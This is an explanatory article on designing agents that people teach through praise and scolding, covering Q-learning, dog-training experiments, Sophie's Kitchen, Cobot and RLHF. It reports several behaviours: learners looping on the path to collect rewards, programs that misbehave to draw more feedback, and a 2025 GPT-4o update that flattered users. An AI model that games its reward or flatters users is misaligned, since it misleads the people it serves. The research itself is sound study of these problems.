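# Designing AI agents that people can teach

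## Why engineers need a model of the human teacher

A teachable agent is a program or robot that learns a behaviour from a person. The person may praise or scold it, choose between two of its attempts, correct it, show it what to do, or explain. Many such agents use reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In the textbook case, a programmer fixes the rule for the score in advance. A person's praise differs from a score set by a fixed rule, and this difference causes failures that at first look like faults in the algorithm.

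A dog's owner wants him to walk up the garden path and into the house without trampling the flowerbeds, so she gives him a biscuit for every step along the path towards the door. If the dog is simply collecting biscuits, his best plan is to walk up the path, go back and walk up it again, without ever going in. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested a version of this with 180 people. Each person trained a simulated dog over ten short "days", responding to every step with a shock, a scolding, nothing, praise or a biscuit. By the end, the dogs had learned to keep to the path, whichever algorithm they ran. But those whose algorithm maximised reward tended to stay outside in a positive reward cycle (a loop that earns net positive feedback each time round), and their teachers kept rewarding them for it.

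It's hard to say whether the teacher or the learner went wrong. Biscuits on the path make sense as comments on each step, and pacing up and down is the correct behaviour for an algorithm that maximises reward.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learner is the *agent*. At each moment it is in a *state*, here Fido's position in the yard, and takes an *action*, such as a step to a neighbouring tile. Its *policy* is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and the *target policy* is the behaviour the teacher wants it to learn. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. Its objective is to maximise total reward over the long run, so a step that earns nothing now may still be worth taking if it leads to more reward later.

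An agent that always takes the action it currently rates highest may never discover a better one, so most agents also *explore*. A common rule, called ε-greedy, takes the top-rated action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. This is a problem for a teacher, who can't tell a random action from a chosen one. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in a later dog-training experiment, reported in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, by making a squirrel appear whenever the dog was about to move at random.

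The *discount factor*, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. At 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward two steps away for 81%. At 0, only immediate reward counts. The *learning rate*, α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one piece of feedback moves the learner's estimate.

Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, puts these together. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s,a) for every state s and action a. The entry estimates the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes that action there and chooses well afterwards. After each step the algorithm revises one entry:

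Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′))

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is its new state, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest Q-value among the actions available there. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest evidence, and α sets the weights.

Suppose α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. Fido stands on a path tile, A, where his entry for stepping forward is 0. He steps forward to tile B, where his best entry is 1, and his owner praises him, which counts as +0.5. The entry for stepping forward from A becomes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.7. Of that increase, 0.45 came from the best entry at tile B and 0.25 from the praise.

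Now Fido turns round and steps back to A, and she scolds him just as strongly, at −0.5. His estimate for stepping back was 0, and the highest estimate at A is the 0.7 he has just learned. The same formula gives 0.5 × (−0.5 + 0.9 × 0.7) = 0.065, so the estimate for the step she scolded has gone up. Going forward still rates higher, so this update alone won't make Fido turn back. But if praise outweighs scolding by enough, repeated updates can lift the estimate for turning back above the estimate for going indoors. With γ at 0, the same scolding would have lowered the estimate to −0.25, which is presumably what she intended.

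### The assumption inside the algorithm

*Evaluative feedback*, such as praise, a score or a scolding, rates how good or bad the learner's behaviour was. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes it from an ordinary reward function by its source, since the feedback comes from somebody watching, whereas a reward function belongs to a particular environment.

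A teacher's *mental model* of a learner is her set of beliefs about what the learner knows and how it learns, and it shapes what she rewards. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with parents who give a small child a sticker for using the toilet. They may think of the sticker as an incentive, expecting the child to use the toilet again because she loves stickers. Or they may think of it as a comment, expecting her to work out that she did the right thing because she knows stickers aren't given for nothing. The parents give the same sticker in both cases, but the second approach works only if the child thinks about what they meant by it.

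The same question arises with large language models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, usually by comparing them. Developers use these judgements to train a "reward model" that scores outputs, then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring outputs more likely. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides RLHF into these two training stages, reward modelling and fine-tuning. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds an earlier step, training a language model that can follow users' questions, and treats RLHF as one part of a longer process called post-training.

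Every learning algorithm contains an assumption about what feedback means. Q-learning treats feedback as a quantity to accumulate. An *action-signalling learner* treats it as evidence about which action the teacher considers correct. RLHF usually relies on a preference model, an assumed formula linking what a person values to which of two behaviours they say they prefer. If people mean something else by their feedback, more of it can make the agent's behaviour worse. Random mistakes in teaching tend to cancel out over many pieces of feedback, but when the algorithm systematically misinterprets feedback, more of it reinforces the wrong lesson.

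The dog experiment offers some direct evidence for this. Ho and colleagues gave some of the reward-maximising dogs a map of the yard so that they could plan ahead. These dogs were more capable learners, but people had less success teaching them the whole task than teaching the dogs without a map. People also gave the planners slightly more reward for the intermediate steps, and those rewards kept them on the path.

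In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that its changes, taken together, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A user may press thumbs-up because an answer is right or because it is agreeable, and the button records both in the same way. The update was not a clean test of the ratings' effect, because it changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offered its diagnosis as an early assessment. Still, the company accepted that the problem was the designer's to solve,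 writing that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

If the task is a single choice, such as whether to press a lever, rewarding the right choice works whether the learner treats the reward as something to accumulate or as feedback on its choice. This distinction also makes no difference for a learner that ignores future reward. Problems arise only when the task has several steps and the learner looks ahead, but that describes most of what people would want to teach a robot or a software agent.

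People adapt to the agents they teach, but only up to a point. In the Sophie's Kitchen study, where people trained a simulated robot cook, participants dropped a type of feedback once they noticed that it had no special effect. But in the dog experiment, people teaching reward-maximising dogs didn't cut their rewards for path steps any more than people teaching action-signalling dogs did, even as the dogs exploited those rewards. Chuang and colleagues also raise a fairness concern, which is that when people and machines get along, it's often because the people have learned how to deal with the machine, and not everyone is in a position to do that.

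They also proved a result about an ideal teacher who knows exactly how a Q-learner updates its table and can give feedback of any size. Such a teacher needs the same expected number of steps to teach any Q-learner in the family they studied, whatever its learning rate and discount factor, provided the learners start with the same ranking of actions. So if ordinary people find one of these learners much easier to teach than another, the likely explanation is what people expect of a learner, or limits on the feedback they can give, rather than some learners being unteachable. Engineers therefore need a model of the teacher, because the properties of the algorithm alone won't predict how the teaching will go.

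### From Cobot to socially guided machine learning

Researchers ran into these problems as soon as they let the public reward an agent. Cobot was a software agent in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community. It spent most of its time in the virtual Living Room, where every few minutes it chose among nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two users or starting a "roll call", a local word game. Users could reward or punish it with explicit commands. It also counted a hug as a weaker reward and a spank as a weaker punishment. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues reported that over five months, from May to October 2000, it took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 reward and punishment events from 254 users.

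Cobot's average reward fell over time, which by the usual measure meant the experiment had failed. Isbell and colleagues gave two reasons to doubt that measure. Users' tastes changed, so something they first enjoyed could later annoy them, and once Cobot behaved as they wished, they saw no need to keep rewarding it. "User M", who gave the most feedback (594 events), clearly liked roll calls. The policy Cobot learned for that user chose them with probability 0.99, compared with 0.11 if it had chosen evenly among its nine actions. Yet User M also gave feedback less often as the months went on. An engineer who looked only at the average reward would have concluded that a well-trained agent was getting worse.

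Other features of the episode recur in later work. Feedback was scarce and uneven, with 218 of the 254 users giving 20 events or fewer. Some feedback was also credited to the wrong action. Cobot had older abilities for answering users who addressed it, and when people rewarded or punished those replies, the learning algorithm credited the feedback to whatever Cobot had last done on its own initiative. The designers did anticipate one human problem, that a few enthusiasts would supply much of the training, so they had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user to keep any one person's tastes from taking over.

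With Cobot, the teacher's role was to supply a number. In the mid-2000s, a group at the MIT Media Lab proposed a larger role under the name "socially guided machine learning". Thomaz and Breazeal stated in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that people will teach machines through a social and collaborative process, and will expect machines to take part in it. They observed that researchers had focused much more on algorithms that perform well alone than on how well a person and a machine perform together. Even when researchers designed systems for human input, they often restricted the teacher to a special language or form of interaction without asking how people want to teach. According to the MIT Media Lab's *Socially Guided Machine Learning* page, the group wanted the teacher to guide the learner's exploration and the learner to show how much it has understood, so that each adjusts to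 the other.

That was more a research agenda than a finding, and its claim that social learning improves the underlying algorithm needed experimental testing. The narrower idea that people's feedback isn't ordinary reward has held up well. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) judged that research treating feedback as ordinary reward had had limited success in both human-robot interaction and developmental psychology. Language models haven't settled the matter. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note that a person's feedback may concern a particular action, a mistaken guess about their goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and they warn against treating these signals as interchangeable.

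### Where to repair a mismatch

When the teacher's meaning and the algorithm's assumption come apart, a designer can change the learner, the interface or the teacher.

Changing the learner means changing how it interprets feedback. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) wrote two algorithms that treat feedback as discrete communication, whose meaning depends on the behaviour being taught and on the trainer's strategy. For some trainers, silence carries information, which an algorithm misses if it treats silence as a reward of zero. In the Fido experiment, this kind of change was enough. People who trained action-signalling dogs could teach the whole task, while a separate group who trained reward-maximising dogs struggled to get them indoors.

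Engineers can also adapt the interface to how people teach. Thomaz and Breazeal found that people were using rewards to suggest what the robot should do next, so they added a separate channel for guidance. They also made the robot look at the objects it might use before acting, so that a teacher could see when it was undecided.

The teacher can instead change her feedback. Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who gave moderate punishments for backward steps and trips into the garden and kept the large reward for entering the house by the path. That strategy taught every learner in the study, including the action-signalling ones. The human participants mostly didn't find it, even with ten days of practice and a bonus that they believed depended on the dog's performance. Changing how people teach therefore means explaining the strategy to each new person or coaching them, whereas a better learner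 needs to be built only once. But to build it, the designer has to commit to a guess about how people teach, and the guess may be wrong.

The following sections cover these repairs in the order an engineer would make them: observing how people teach; choosing how the learner interprets feedback, its update rule and its settings; choosing the form of instruction; finding out what teachers misunderstand and making the learner's progress visible; helping the teacher; and testing the result.

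## Observe how people give feedback

A designer can test a guess about how people teach before she builds anything on it. She asks people who have never trained a machine to teach a rough version of the agent, and records what they do. She doesn't need a large sample or even a finished agent. Most of the studies below had fewer than a hundred participants, and several used a robot that wasn't learning at all.

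### Sophie's Kitchen

By 2006 several research groups had let people reward a learning agent, and most treated a person's reward like any other reward from the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked whether people would give rewards that way. They built a video game in which a virtual robot called Sophie stands between a shelf, a table and an oven and must learn to bake a cake. She has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, and Sophie can choose from two to seven actions in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, give her a reward of −1 and end the attempt.

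Sophie ran standard Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. Eighteen people trained her for as long as they liked, then earned between $5 and $10 depending on how much of the task she could do alone. They could drag the mouse at any moment to send her a reward between −1 and +1, and could click on an object first to show that the reward was about that object. The algorithm didn't use this information, but the researchers recorded it as a clue to what the teacher had in mind. The researchers told participants that they could give Sophie feedback but not instructions.

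All but one of the 18 participants succeeded in teaching Sophie, and many tried to tell her what to do anyway. A teacher commenting on what Sophie has just done should click on the object Sophie last used. Eight participants did this with fewer than half of their object rewards. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at positive rewards for an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. There is nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so the teacher must have meant "use that next". Fifteen of the 18 participants gave rewards like this.

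A Q-learner can't use this *anticipatory guidance* as intended. Suppose Sophie has just put the spoon back on the shelf, an action with an estimated value of 0, and her teacher sends +1 about the bowl, hoping that she'll pick it up. If every action in the new state also has an estimated value of 0, the update gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × (1 + 0.75 × 0) = 0.3. This raises Sophie's estimate for putting down the spoon but doesn't change her estimate for picking up the bowl.

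On average, 69.8% of people's rewards were positive. Most participants showed this *positive bias* in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly, which counts against the researchers' first suspicion that she had earned the rewards by improving. Thomaz and colleagues offered two explanations. People may have treated Sophie as a social being who needed encouragement, and several said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from positive feedback. Or they may have given up on punishment because it seemed to do nothing, since a Q-learner doesn't visibly react to it.

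The experiment couldn't show whether people praised more than they scolded to encourage the learner or because they had decided that scolding doesn't work. Making the learner react visibly to scolding should help in the second case but do little in the first. If people scold freely at the start and taper off when nothing happens, they have probably decided that scolding doesn't work. If they hardly scold from the start, they are more likely trying to encourage the learner. Either way, excess praise can contribute to the positive reward cycles that kept Fido out of the house, so it matters when choosing the discount factor.

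The third finding was that Sophie's teachers gave more feedback as training went on, which surprised the researchers because Cobot's users had given less as the months went by. The ratio of rewards to actions averaged 0.77 and rose over the first three quarters of training, until many people were giving about one reward per action. In interviews, participants said that at some point they had realised their feedback was working, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many described her as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements. That's a fair description of how a Q-learner looks from outside, because what it has learned shows only when it starts again after a failure. But Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so people gave the most feedback at a stage when it was less useful.

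The two results are compatible because Sophie's teachers had one paid session and a definite goal, whereas Cobot's users lived alongside it for months. An hour-long pilot won't show how people's feedback will change over a year.

The sample was also small, at 18 people, and a software error interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only 13 people. The participants knew more about machine learning than most of the public. These limits don't cast doubt on the guidance finding, which appeared in nearly every participant, but the exact percentages are specific to one game.

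### Where the positive bias disappears

Students who taught a program to play Tetris, in experiments described below, showed the same bias, giving more positive than negative feedback in every condition. In two studies of chatbot users, negative feedback was more common. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. About 82% expressed no explicit judgement of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations by hand and also found that people often complained in later turns and rarely praised.

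This is probably because chatbot users usually aren't trying to teach. They move on after a good answer, but they have to point out a bad one to get what they wanted. The 1% probably understates how satisfied people were, because some of the "neutral" messages were follow-up questions that suggest interest. Still, a designer who plans to learn from ordinary use shouldn't expect as much praise as people give when they sit down to train something.

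Praise does not always mark good behaviour either. Liu and colleagues found that users tended to praise a model for complying with requests it should have refused. People also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses. Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 such complaints in a dataset of some 186,000 examples (0.3%). When they left the correction out, their smaller reward model's accuracy on cases where refusal was right fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. A pattern this rare would be easy to miss in a summary of the data, so somebody has to read the messages.

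### How the learner's behaviour changes the feedback

*How humans teach agents*, by Knox, Glass and colleagues, describes the Tetris experiments. Student participants pressed one key to reward the program's last move and another to punish it. The program learned to predict this feedback and chose the move it predicted the teacher would rate highest. In the first experiment, 27 people knew they were teaching, while 30 believed they were criticising a recording. The researchers disagreed beforehand about which group would do better. The groups gave feedback about equally often, and their programs played about equally well. For both measures, a Bayesian analysis found that no difference was more than four times as probable as a difference.

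The wording of the instructions seemed to matter more. In the first experiment, the researchers told people to press a key if the program had made a good or bad move. In the second, they told people to press it if they felt it necessary to reward or punish, and people in a nearly identical condition gave less feedback than in the first.

The second experiment tested whether a program can get more attention from its teacher by misbehaving. One group's program always played the move it rated best. Another group's program played worse when its teacher's feedback dropped off. A third group saw similar misbehaviour, but timed to another teacher's silences, so that the researchers could separate the effect of bad moves from that of their timing. The program tracked feedback with a running average in which each move counted for a fifth as much as the one after it. If a teacher who had responded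 to every move skipped one, the average fell from 1 to 0.2, which was low enough to make the program play worse.

Across all participants, misbehaviour made no significant difference to how often people gave feedback, and the misbehaving programs learned worse. The predicted increase in feedback appeared only among people who had trained their programs well. In that group, the program that reacted to silence drew more feedback than the well-behaved one, but the comparison was between 10 people and 16, selected afterwards by their results, and the difference missed the usual threshold for significance. These results don't justify Knox and colleagues' presentation of misbehaviour as a way to increase feedback. The evidence that it harms learning is stronger. They suggest that bad moves may have taught the program to distinguish between mediocre options when it needed to distinguish between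 the best ones, or that frustrated teachers gave worse feedback, and a designer who counted only key presses would miss both problems.

A learner's track record also affects which mistakes people let pass. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, had 60 people supervise a robot arm as it placed coloured shapes in matching holes. Participants could grab the arm and redirect it whenever they wanted. They believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script. Without corrections, an incompetent version of the robot would have succeeded in 25% of its 64 trials and a competent version in 75%.

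People tended to withhold corrections that the incompetent robot needed and to give the competent one corrections it didn't need, although the researchers had expected them to trust the competent robot and overlook its errors. Fatigue may explain part of this pattern, since the incompetent robot was heading for a mistake in 48 of 64 trials. Researchers call feedback *policy-dependent* when it varies with how the learner has been behaving as well as with the action itself. Here, silence doesn't mean approval, and a learner that treated it as approval would be wrong most often early in training, when it makes the most mistakes.

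Errors also change the form of feedback. In *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics*, Huang, Sheidlower and colleagues (2024) showed people videos of a robot arm making a salad. When 32 of them had to choose between rating the robot "good" or "bad" and telling it which way to move, they tended to rate successes and give instructions after errors. But they used ratings more when the robot tipped dishwasher pods into the bowl than they did for other mistakes. One person explained that the robot lacked a concept, which is hard to teach through a series of movements. Another 30 people could type whatever they liked. After the robot failed to grab a cup of tomatoes, a few encouraged it, and one wrote "you'll get it next time". An algorithm that went by the tone of the message would count that as a reward for missing the cup.

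### Teachers who score the same mistake differently

People who agree on the goal can still disagree about what counts as progress. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (2025), Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The player has to pick three cards out of twelve that form a "set", meaning they are all the same or all different on each of four features (number, shape, colour and fill). Every board had exactly one solution.

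A wrong choice can be nearly right in two ways. It may contain one or two solution cards, or its cards may obey the rule on some features. Suppose the robot picks two solution cards and a third that breaks the rule on three features. A teacher who counts solution cards will think the choice is close, while one who counts the features that obey the rule will think it's a long way off.

For each person, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted scores from the number of solution cards and the number of features that obeyed the rule. Seven people gave significant weight only to features, nine only to cards and 20 to both. The regressions explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores on average, so most people had their own fairly consistent way of scoring.

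Georgiou and colleagues then used each person's equation to label 10 million simulated boards, this time with eight cards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of labels. On new boards, the networks found the right answer 62.9% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 100%. This range is striking because anyone who gives credit for cards or for features gives the correct answer the top score. Some scoring rules must have been harder for the networks to learn. One plausible reason is that the features are visible on the three chosen cards, but a network has to find the solution before it can count how many of those cards belong to it.

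People's familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game made no significant difference to how well their strategies trained the network. With only 36 people, a modest effect could have gone unnoticed, and different strategies might work better with another algorithm. Still, a designer has to test whether a knowledgeable teacher's scores train the learner well, even when those scores are consistent.

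### What people say they would do

In most of these studies, researchers decided in advance which signals people could send. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) did not limit the signals in *Teaching is a Process*. They showed 34 people recordings of two simulated robots in training, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication towards a patient. Each recording had three parts, from early, middle and late in training, and after each part participants wrote how they would help the robot learn better. The researchers sorted the 204 answers into triggers, objectives, signals and strategies, which make up their TOSS framework.

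A *trigger* is the behaviour that prompts the teacher to act. People judged whether it was a habit or a one-off, whether to measure it against the task or the robot's earlier performance, and whether they wanted to see it. An *objective* is what the teacher hopes to change, which may be how the robot moves, what it achieves or what it knows. *Signals* include evaluative feedback, corrective advice, demonstrations, information about the task and deliberate withholding. A *strategy* is the overall plan. Some participants wanted to coach the robot, while others would have added a sensor, removed some furniture or left it to explore. One wrote that they would encourage "shorter, more precise movements" because the robot sometimes lurched sideways. In TOSS terms, the trigger was an occasional error, the objective was precision, the signal was corrective advice and the strategy was coaching.

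Treating withheld feedback as a signal fits the evidence that silence can carry meaning, which some learning algorithms are designed to use. But the example from Hilpert and colleagues supports the idea only weakly. Their participant would "not move anything around" once the robot had begun to learn the best path, which sounds more like a plan for the room than a message to the robot.

They also make the larger claim that interactive studies can't reveal how people naturally teach. They argue that a teacher adjusts her feedback to make up for a poor learner's faults, so researchers record a "reactive mask". Some evidence supports them. Sophie's teachers abandoned object rewards that didn't seem to work. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of robot teaching, including three in which scripted gaze or responsiveness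 made a robot appear to adapt. People exaggerated their actions and changed their timing even though the robot was learning nothing from them.

But the salad study, which Hilpert and colleagues cite as evidence of this compensation, used recordings, so its participants weren't adapting to a live learner. The Tetris players gave feedback about as often whether or not they thought they were teaching, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim.

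Asking people what they would do distorts the results, partly because they don't have to do it. They can propose a new sensor without having to build it, or promise patient coaching without having to sit through an hour of it. The question also invited people to step in, and they had just read an introduction to robot teaching. One researcher did the main coding, although colleagues reviewed it at length. Hilpert and colleagues call their results an exploratory "glimpse" and want them tested with a live robot.

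Designers also need to observe how people compensate for a learner's flaws, because their users will be teaching an imperfect learner and the algorithm will receive whatever feedback they give. Open questions are more useful for finding out what people would like to say but have no button for.

### What to log in a pilot study

A pilot can use both methods, starting with recordings and an open question and then letting people teach a prototype. The Sophie's Kitchen log is a good minimum. It recorded the time of every action, state change, reward, disaster and success, and the object each reward referred to. The researchers also interviewed people afterwards. A designer should also log the moments when a teacher could have responded and didn't, and mark any action the learner chose at random. Dallas and colleagues recommend comparing when the model updates with when the teacher could first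 see a change.

Speech and video are worth recording as well. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) analyzed people's reactions to robot errors in real-world settings and found that about 98% of errors drew a reaction and 58% drew an unprompted comment with further information about the error. People took 18.81 seconds on average to react, and the delay varied very widely. A log that keeps only the few seconds after each action would lose many of these reactions or attach them to the wrong action.

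| Pattern in the log | Likely design problem | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| People reward objects that the learner hasn't used yet | They want to guide the next action and have no channel for it | Ask what the reward was for |
| People mostly praise a learner that still performs badly | They are encouraging it, or think that scolding has no effect | See whether scolding tails off when the learner doesn't react |
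| People try one kind of feedback, then drop it | The algorithm ignores it, or its effect is invisible | Trace what the algorithm does with it |
| A teacher lets an error pass that she corrected earlier | Her feedback depends on the learner's record | Show the same error after good and bad runs |
| Two teachers consistently score one mistake differently | They give partial credit for different things | Train a separate learner on each teacher's scores |
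| People ask for new sensors or an easier task | The interface only lets them coach | Ask what they would change first |

A fall in feedback is harder to interpret, because teachers give less of it both when they are satisfied, as Cobot's users were, and when they are discouraged. Plotting feedback against the learner's performance will often show which is the case. If performance is flat while feedback falls, the designer should ask people why they stopped before she changes the algorithm.

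## Decide what a reward or punishment means

After a pilot study, the designer has a log of praise and scolding. Before she chooses a learning rule, she has to decide how the learner should interpret each entry. A dog, for example, can treat a biscuit as something to collect or as evidence about what its owner wants it to do. The designer can use some arithmetic to work out when these two interpretations lead to different behaviour.

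### Two readings of a biscuit

Ho and colleagues set their dog-training experiments in a yard of nine tiles:

| Path | Path | House |
|---|---|---|
| Path | Garden | Garden |
| Path (start) | Garden | Garden |

Fido should go up twice and then right twice. The feedback for each step, f, is −1 for a shock, −0.5 for scolding, 0 for doing nothing, +0.5 for praise and +1 for a biscuit.

A reward-maximising learner takes the step with the highest discounted total of present and later feedback:

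Q = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

An action-signalling learner begins with a list of policies that the teacher might have in mind. In this yard there are 2,592 of them, one for each way of choosing a direction on all eight tiles outside the house. After each piece of feedback, it revises the probability that a given policy is the target, π*:

P(π*|history) ∝ ∏ P(feedback|state, action, π*) · P(π*)

P(π*) is the probability, before any teaching, that π* is the target policy. The learner multiplies it by the likelihood of each piece of feedback so far, assuming π* is the target, and then rescales the results so they add up to 1 across all policies.

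To do this, the agent has to guess how teachers respond to right and wrong steps. Ho and colleagues used a simple rule in which feedback f has a likelihood of 1/(1+e^(−2f)) if the step is correct under π*, and 1/(1+e^(2f)) if it is wrong. A biscuit has a likelihood of 0.88 if the step was right and 0.12 if it was wrong. For praise, the likelihoods are 0.73 and 0.27. Silence has a likelihood of 0.5 either way, so it gives the agent no evidence about whether the step was right.

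Suppose Fido is on the path tile next to the house and initially treats left, right and down as equally likely to be correct. He steps right and gets a biscuit, which raises the probability that right is correct from a third to 0.88/(0.88 + 0.12 + 0.12), or 0.79. If he later steps down into the garden from the same tile and gets a scolding, the probability that right is correct rises to 0.84.

In a sense this learner also adds up feedback, since praising a step twice has the same effect as giving one biscuit for it. But the learner keeps a separate total for each step, so praise for later steps can't make a scolded step attractive.

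### A loop that pays better than going home

Suppose Fido's owner gives +1 for every correct step and for leaving the garden, and −1 for every error. From the middle-left tile, the correct route is up, right, right. With γ at 0.9, it earns

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71

and the day ends. Fido could instead go up and right, step down into the garden, and go left to the tile where he began. One lap earns 1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 = 1.819. The next lap earns the same but starts four steps later, so it counts for 0.9⁴, or 0.6561, as much. Circling for ever is worth

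(1 + 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729)/(1 − 0.6561) ≈ 5.29

That's nearly twice as much as going home, even though he is punished on every lap. An action-signalling learner given the same feedback learns that moving down is wrong next to the house, and goes indoors.

When γ is 0.7, finishing earns more than looping, 2.19 to 2.04. A lap still earns net positive feedback, so a loop is harmful only if it also earns more than finishing. Ho and colleagues include this condition in the definition they use for a short proof. A reward-maximising learner eventually settles on whatever earns the most reward, so if a loop earns more than the target policy, a teacher who keeps giving the same feedback can't teach that policy. In this example, the loop earns more than finishing once γ passes about 0.74. Knox and Stone, who call such loops "positive circuits", have studied how far ahead a learner should look, as have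 Chuang and colleagues.

A teacher who spotted the problem would find it awkward to fix. With γ at 0.9, she could raise the reward for going indoors, but it would have to exceed 4.18, and the scale stops at 1. Alternatively, she could increase the punishment for stepping into the garden, but it would have to exceed about 2.1, which is also off the scale. Halving the rewards for path steps and for leaving the garden works if she changes nothing else, but if she also softens her punishments from −1 to −0.5, the dog again earns more by looping. Ending the day after a fixed number of steps doesn't reliably fix the problem either. As Ho and colleagues point out, a dog with eight steps could go round the loop once and still get home in time.

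### How people's feedback affects each learner

People who use feedback as an incentive should avoid these loops, or remove them once a learner starts to exploit them, but people who use it as commentary have no reason to. Ho and colleagues tested this prediction in three sets of experiments.

In Experiment 1a, 39 people gave feedback to a "school" of 24 dogs. Each dog took a single step, and together they covered every possible move in the yard. Afterwards, people said which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to nothing. The researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the teacher's own answers implied that a dog would find it worthwhile. Even so, 36 of the 39 people had created at least one positive reward cycle. A full six-step lap round the garden earned an average of +1.20. Most people evidently didn't assume that a scolding would put the dog off, since 35 thought he would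 accept two scoldings to get four praises.

The scale might have confused people by mixing treats with words, so in Experiment 1b, 40 people used only physical feedback (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and another 40 used only verbal feedback. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group. People were therefore using even biscuits and shocks the way they used words.

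Teachers reduced their rewards for intermediate steps only modestly after a dog began performing perfectly. Rewarding every step would be a sensible way to start if they later tapered off more. In Experiment 2a, 37 people trained one dog for eight days. The dog followed a script, improving until it was perfect on days six and seven, then walking the six-step loop on day eight. People still gave that lap +0.67 on average, and rewards for the intermediate steps had shrunk slightly, to an estimated 0.65. In Experiment 2b, 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row, and those rewards fell to an estimated 0.43, still close to full praise.

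People in these experiments also rated the dog's ability and improvement each day. In Experiment 2a, their ratings of ability followed the script closely, with an average correlation of 0.95, but the correlation for improvement was only 0.44. In 2015, Ho and colleagues reported 0.85 for improvement in what appears to be the same experiment. The lower figure is more believable because Experiment 2b produced a similar one, 0.49. Teachers can judge roughly how good a learner is, but they are much less reliable at judging how much it has improved since the day before. A designer who asks them to reward progress should expect noisy feedback.

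The Fido study described earlier, in which the dogs actually learned, was Experiment 3a. Ho and colleagues ran two more versions, also with 180 people each. All three versions divided people among four reward-maximising learners and two action-signalling ones. In 3a, the dogs took a fifth of their steps at random. Experiment 3b removed the random steps so that people could see exactly what the dogs had learned. In 3c, the learner was a four-year-old called Alex, who had to reach the bathroom without walking on a white carpet.

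The main result held in all three versions. People had more success teaching the whole task to action-signalling learners, and they didn't withdraw the rewards that reward-maximising learners exploited. In 3b, they even gave reward-maximising dogs slightly more reward for steps near the end of the path.

Some of the reward-maximising dogs were "optimistic": they began by assuming that untried actions were valuable. This makes a learner explore more thoroughly and usually helps it find the behaviour that brings the most reward. In both dog versions, it also made the learner harder to teach (the result for Alex was mixed). Less thorough learners sometimes got home because they hadn't found the loop. A designer who responds to looping by installing a more powerful optimiser will probably make it worse.

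### Testing the conclusion

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using feedback as communication, but their data only partly support this. When they grouped the participants in Experiment 1a by their feedback, 15 people rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. But 16 others rewarded a dog for stepping onto any tile of the permitted path, even when it was walking away from the house. Neither the communication account nor the reinforcement account had predicted this.

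With such a teacher, a reward-maximising dog can loop between two tiles and earn a reward with every step. The basic action-signalling learner has trouble with her too. On the middle-left tile, it gets equal rewards for going up and for going down, so it can't tell which is correct.

These people probably understood the task, since 11 of the 16 mentioned getting to the house when asked what they were teaching. Ho and colleagues suggest they may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed that the dog could already tell a path from a garden. The basic learner can't represent that distinction because it treats every tile separately. Mirsky and colleagues argue that an agent must recognise when its representation can't express what a person is trying to teach, and this is a small example of that problem.

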